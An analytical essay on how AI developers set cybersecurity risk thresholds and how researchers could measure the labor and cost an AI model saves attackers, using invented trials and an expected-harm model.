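In April 2025 OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in cybersecurity. OpenAI was judging the models against a threshold of severe harm rather than comparing them with a search engine, so the finding could have been correct even if the models were already saving ordinary criminals many hours.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. It was particularly concerned that models could work on their own for longer, which enables brute-force attacks that succeed by trying many possibilities. Unattended work saves labor, but the scores don't compare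 the models' time or cost with a human attacker's.

By August 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models High, and could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical. A High rating requires strong safeguards before release, so OpenAI's leading models need protections against misuse under any reading of the wording about scale.

The wording matters more for cheaper models, such as the open ones that attackers run inside ready-made hacking frameworks. A model can be too weak to reach a High threshold but still able to try stolen passwords for hours. OpenAI's legal framework covers only models that count as frontier models in California or as posing systemic risk in the EU. Those definitions depend on the computing power used in training, so a small model could fall outside them even when it runs in a well-designed attack program.

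### Why developers aim at the gravest harms

Developers do not rely on thresholds alone, which is a good reply to the complaint that their thresholds ignore ordinary crime. OpenAI says it sets its thresholds high so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety measures also address lesser harms. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. Companies handle most routine misuse through usage policies, under which they can block requests and close accounts.

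High thresholds also make sense because of what they trigger: when a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level, the company has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If any large saving of labor were enough to reach that level, a good programming assistant might qualify, and the threshold would no longer distinguish the most dangerous models from merely useful ones.

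Another reason is that dispersed harm leaves time to respond. OpenAI tracks only risks whose severe harms are felt immediately or can't be remedied. If an agent robs 100,000 companies over a year, the first thousand thefts give everyone else a warning. Google similarly recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach its cyber threshold, because automated defenses and social adaptation could limit the damage if someone stole one.

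That argument is persuasive for banks and large software companies, but weaker for the victims in the test case, which already had warnings and free updates and didn't act on them. The losses could keep growing long after the first reports.

These are good reasons not to halt development over an agent like this one, but a company could respond with milder measures. Google already has a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which covers "significant but not severe" harm and calls for proportionate safeguards. It introduced these lower levels in April 2026 and may extend them to other risks, but that version of its framework has none for cyberattacks.

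## Whether saved labor can be measured and given a threshold

A developer can't set a threshold for saved labor without a way to measure it, and few tests of AI hacking are designed to do so. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object that most tests record only whether a model can do a task, when risk also depends on how often attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. They list four reasons an attacker might adopt an AI tool: it cuts costs, it lets one person attack many victims at once, it takes little skill to use, or it helps get past defenses. They want researchers to publish economic figures alongside test scores and to compare models with the tools attackers already use.

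Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own test shows how much a score can differ from a judgment of risk. They wrote 100 requests for routine help a hacker might want, such as fixing a script, and gave them to three leading models of 2024. The models answered at least 90% of the requests and got between 33% and 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because a chatbot that answers one question at a time didn't cut costs much or let attackers reach many more victims. However, they based this rating on reasoning and didn't time anyone's work.

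### Hours and dollars per success

The most direct measure of an attack's labor is hours per success, which is the total time participants spend, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. In the invented trial below, 12 people each have up to 40 hours to carry out a known attack on a practice network. Six have only internet search, and the other six also have an AI model.

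| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each person worked | 14, 18, 22, 26, 30, 40 (unfinished) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 40 (unfinished) |
| Completion rate | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average hours of those who finished | 22 | 4 |
| Total hours | 150 | 60 |
| Hours per success | 30 | 12 |
| Cost per successful attack (dollars) | 1,500 | 636 |

In each group, 83% of participants finished, so a researcher who recorded only completion would report no uplift. But the group with the model spent 60% fewer hours per success. Counting only the finishers' times gives a larger effect, a 5.5-fold speedup, because it leaves out the person who worked with the model for 40 hours without finishing.

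A real attacker might give up sooner. If everyone with AI stopped after six hours, the group would still have five successes, at an average of 5.2 hours of work per success. Without AI, the best cutoff is 30 hours, which only lowers the average to 28 hours per success. Researchers should publish each participant's time as well as the totals so that readers can work out what a sensible attacker would do.

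In the last row of the table, labor is valued at $50 an hour, and each attempt with AI adds $30 of computing. Failed attempts can use up most of the computing budget. *AIRTBench* (2025) tested AI agents on red-teaming challenges (practice attacks meant to expose weaknesses). Successful runs typically cost no more than $6.06, while failed runs cost up to $133.35.

Cost per success means little without the success rate. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) priced AI agents' attempts at 39 hacking challenges, including failed runs. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the challenges at $1.16 per solve. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve, at $0.42, but only because it refused most of the challenges almost immediately, and it solved just 9%.

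The measurement also depends on how much the researchers let a model spend. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, its success rate rose from 76% to 86%. The average cost per solve rose from $1.03 to $1.45, and each extra solve cost about $4.60. An attacker with many easy targets would stop at the lower limit and move on, while one who wanted a particular target would keep paying. These figures exclude the time a person would spend reviewing the results.

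### Supervision, parallel targets and skill

When an agent does most of the work, the labor left to measure is the time a person spends choosing targets, writing instructions, checking results and restarting stalled runs. Researchers should log this time rather than ask participants to estimate it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used a hidden timer to record how long about 1,000 people took on short tasks with or without a chatbot, and found that people overestimate how much time AI saves them on simple tasks.

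Supervision time also determines how many targets one person can handle. If an agent needs 30 minutes of attention per target, one person can supervise 16 targets in an eight-hour day, even if each run takes all night. A trial that gives every participant a single target can't show this. Researchers could give each participant 20 practice networks and count the break-ins per day, which would also show whether people make more mistakes when they supervise many runs at once.

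Such a trial needs novices, to show whether more people could attack, and skilled participants, to show how many more attacks existing criminals could carry out. Skilled participants are expensive, however. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing people on 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times as much for experts in a field such as cybersecurity. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks, and this would also reduce the cost.

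### Comparing people with themselves

Some people are so much faster than others that a small trial can miss a large labor saving. Researchers can remove much of this variation by having each participant do one task with AI and a similar task without it.

In the earlier example of ten novices who finished with AI and ten who finished without it, the 95% confidence interval for a 2.2-fold speedup ran from about 0.8 to 6.2. If all 20 instead did one task with AI and one without, and lasting differences between people accounted for three-quarters of the variation (measured on a logarithmic scale), the interval would shrink to between about 1.5 and 3.2, which excludes the possibility that AI made no difference.

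The two tasks have to be different, because a participant who has solved a puzzle once already knows the solution. Researchers therefore need to randomize which task is done with AI and which task comes first. Even then, a participant may learn a technique from the model and use it later in the task without AI, which would make the saving look smaller. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compared separate groups to avoid this carryover. Recruiting participants may be even harder. The LessWrong post quotes METR's observation that software developers decline to take part, or hold back tasks, when they might have to work without AI.

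*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows that a very small trial can detect saved time. Five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, with access to an AI agent assigned at random, and the agent had a statistically significant positive effect. All five also wrote the study, so their expectations may have affected how they worked. They published their session logs so others could check.

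### Attempts that run out of time

An unfinished attempt still contains information. If someone is still working when a 40-hour trial ends, the researchers know that this person needed more than 40 hours. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, and survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for an event to happen, has standard methods for it. In the notation of *NeuralSurv* (2025), the researchers record

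y = min(T, C)

where T is the time the person would have needed and C is the time at which observation stopped. They also note which of the two it was. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) points out that simpler methods treat a censored observation as if the event would never happen, and ignore the order in which events occurred.

In the invented trial, half the group without AI had finished by hour 22, and half the group with AI had finished by hour 4. The completion rate at hour 40 does not show this difference. If people had the same chance of succeeding in every hour they worked, hours per success (total hours divided by successes) would be the best estimate of the average time needed.

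These methods assume that the cutoff is unrelated to how much longer the person would have taken. A time limit that the researchers set in advance meets this condition, but quitting because one is stuck does not. If the unsuccessful person with AI had quit after ten hours, hours per success would have dropped from 12 to 6 even though no one else succeeded. The lower figure correctly measures an attacker's labor per success, because quitting early saves work, but it understates how long the attack takes people who persist. Researchers should therefore record why each person stopped.

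*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can improve a measure such as speed without improving anyone's skill. That is acceptable in a study of attacker labor, since a criminal who gets in faster doesn't need to have learned anything. Under the paper's template for stating results, the invented trial would report roughly that, among people attacking this practice network, access to the model reduced hours per success from 30 to 12 compared with internet search alone, within a 40-hour limit. The template also includes a confidence interval, which would be very wide with only 12 people.

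### From saved hours to expected harm

To turn saved hours into expected harm, researchers also need to know how much effort attackers are willing to make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* combines saved time and willingness in its "uplift model". The model was built to cover novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, but the same steps work for ordinary crime.

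Experts start with a curve, p(t), which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends t hours on it. Next they estimate f(t), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. For each amount of time, they multiply the share of attackers who would spend it by the chance of success, and add up the results. Multiplying that total by the number of attempts in a year, a, and the damage per success, D, gives

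expected yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The risk that an AI assistant adds is this figure with the assistant available minus the figure without it.

In the invented example below, 5,550 people would consider a theft, but most of them would spend no more than 10 hours on it. Without AI, the chance of success is zero after 10 hours of work, 2% after 50, 20% after 250, and 40% after 1,250 or more. AI does four-fifths of the work, so 10 hours with it accomplish as much as 50 without it.

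| Most hours a person would spend | People | Chance without AI | Thefts without AI | Chance with AI | Thefts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0% | 0 | 2% | 100 |
| 50 | 500 | 2% | 10 | 20% | 100 |
| 250 | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40% | 20 |
| Total | 5,550 | | 20 | | 220 |

With the AI, thefts rise 11-fold, and the additional thefts, at $20,000 each, add $4 million a year in losses. Yet in a trial that gave everyone 1,250 hours, 40% of each group would complete the task, because people with enough time can do everything the AI does.

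The 5,000 people in the first row would not have tried without AI, since ten hours of work would have given them no chance of success. The published model assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, so it would leave them out if experts counted only existing attackers. Given only the 550 people who already had some chance of success, it would predict 120 thefts instead of 220. To include newcomers, the developer has to count everyone who might attack, or let the number of attempts rise as the required hours fall.

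The model counts safeguards as extra time. Testers try to get the assistant to answer harmful requests and record how long it takes, and the developer adds that time to the attacker's work. Suppose safeguards add 40 hours to each thief's work. People with a ten-hour limit drop out again. Those with a 50-hour limit have ten hours left to work with the AI, which gives them the same 2% chance as before. Those with a 250-hour limit have 210 hours left, equivalent to 1,050 hours without AI, and their chance might be 38%. The total is 0 + 10 + 19 = 29 thefts a year, so the assistant now adds 9 instead of 200.

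Researchers can directly measure a version of the first curve for AI agents, with effort measured in computing instead of hours. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved agents' performance on simulated attacks by up to 59%. Nobody has comparable data on how much effort criminals are willing to put in. The safety case describes its model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warns that a developer who makes every estimate pessimistic will raise false alarms.

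### Objections to a cost threshold

Any useful tool might exceed a threshold based on saved labor. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an AI agent that helps administrators manage the rules on who can log in to a company's systems. Administrators using the agent finished their work 43% faster at the same level of accuracy, but that time saving is no reason to restrict it.

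Measuring the cost of a whole attack solves part of the problem. If programming accounts for a tenth of a ransomware gang's costs, an assistant that makes programming 43% cheaper reduces the cost of an attack by only about 4%. But a general-purpose agent that can do most office work can probably also do most of the work of a fraud, and developers can't easily separate the two uses. The models that Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested answered 64% to 81% of requests that stated a malicious purpose, and at least 90% when the wording was neutral. The researchers thought refusing the neutral versions would often be excessive.

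The response a threshold triggers therefore matters. A large fall in cost per success could prompt a closer study of likely attackers without automatically restricting the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* takes a similar approach, with lower capability levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

A harder problem is that nobody knows how strongly attackers respond when attacks take less labor. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, even though AI had made phishing messages easier to write. An industry group saw phishing rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, and it attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. This suggests that scammers were short of web addresses rather than text, although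 they may also have been slow to adopt AI.

A developer can deal with some of this uncertainty by calculating a range. In the theft example, suppose only 1% of the 5,000 potential newcomers would attempt a theft. They would add one theft instead of 100, and the total would be 121, still six times the number without AI. The large estimated increase depends less on the newcomers than on whether existing thieves can collect the money from all their new successes.

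Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the view that researchers should test capabilities broadly because nobody can predict which ones criminals will adopt. They accept that their own list of factors is incomplete, but answer that researchers have limited time and have to set priorities. Economic measures could help researchers set those priorities even when the measures are too rough for a threshold.

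Volunteers also differ from criminals, who risk arrest and keep what they steal. As Paskov and colleagues note, researchers can't recruit real attackers, so their estimates depend on how closely the tasks and incentives match the real situation. Paying participants per success instead of per hour would help, because it would give them a reason to give up on hopeless targets. The ratio of hours with AI to hours without it may apply to criminals better than the hours themselves, because a volunteer who is slower than a criminal is probably slower in both conditions. But a trial with volunteers can't measure how many people are willing to break the law.

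Prices and models change quickly. Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial with the chatbots of 2025, and Sperisen and colleagues found that by April 2026 agents could solve the same challenges for less than $20 in total. If researchers report human hours, tokens and prices separately, anyone can update the total as these change. In the 12-person trial, free computing would lower the cost per success only from $636 to $600, because labor is nearly the whole cost. For an agent that works alone, halving the price of computing would nearly halve the cost of an attack. Tests of such agents are also cheap to repeat, so a developer could rerun them for every model and save human trials for major changes.

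### What a threshold could measure

A threshold on expected harm would most closely fit the concern about cheap attacks. If the limit were $1 million a year in added losses, the AI in the theft example would exceed it without safeguards ($4 million) and fall well below it with them ($180,000). The threshold would apply whether or not the method was new or the victims were well defended. The developer could estimate the harm with the safety case's model or the four-factor formula from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but either estimate would depend on guesses about attackers.

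Under the safety case, the developer also keeps testing its safeguards after release and fixes any problem within a month. In one simulation, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a method of defeating all the safeguards appeared. A month was therefore fast enough, but only because each attempt took a long time. Criminals who can complete a fraud in an afternoon would do much of their damage before the developer responded.

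Comparing attackers' costs with defenders' costs requires fewer guesses about criminals. In the invoice fraud, AI reduces the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $70. If a business spends $20 to check an invoice by phone, the attacker used to spend 50 times as much as the defender and now spends 3.5 times as much. If AI also halves the cost of checking, the attacker spends 7 times as much. A developer could limit how far a model may reduce the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's. Tests that cover only attacks can't measure the defender's cost, and Sperisen and colleagues caution that such tests leave out whatever AI does for defense.

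Kassianik and colleagues measured both attack and defense, using investigations of recorded security incidents as the defensive task. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its defensive score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, whereas a larger budget had clearly improved its attacks. The two scores come from different kinds of task, so they don't show whether attackers or defenders would win. A cost ratio also assumes that victims use the defense, but cheaper invoice checks don't help a business that never checks its invoices.

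A developer could instead wait for evidence of misuse, which requires no volunteers or practice networks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online. But a threshold based on misuse takes effect only after people have been harmed, and companies can't see what attackers do with open models on their own computers.

Misuse records could still supply the missing estimate of how attackers respond to lower costs. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested studying staggered product releases, because companies often can't give a new model to everyone at once. A developer could compare fraud reports for accounts that already have the model with those for accounts still waiting for it. If the order of release were unrelated to who the users were, the difference would show how much fraud the model had added among real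 users, at least until criminals on the waiting list bought access from someone else.
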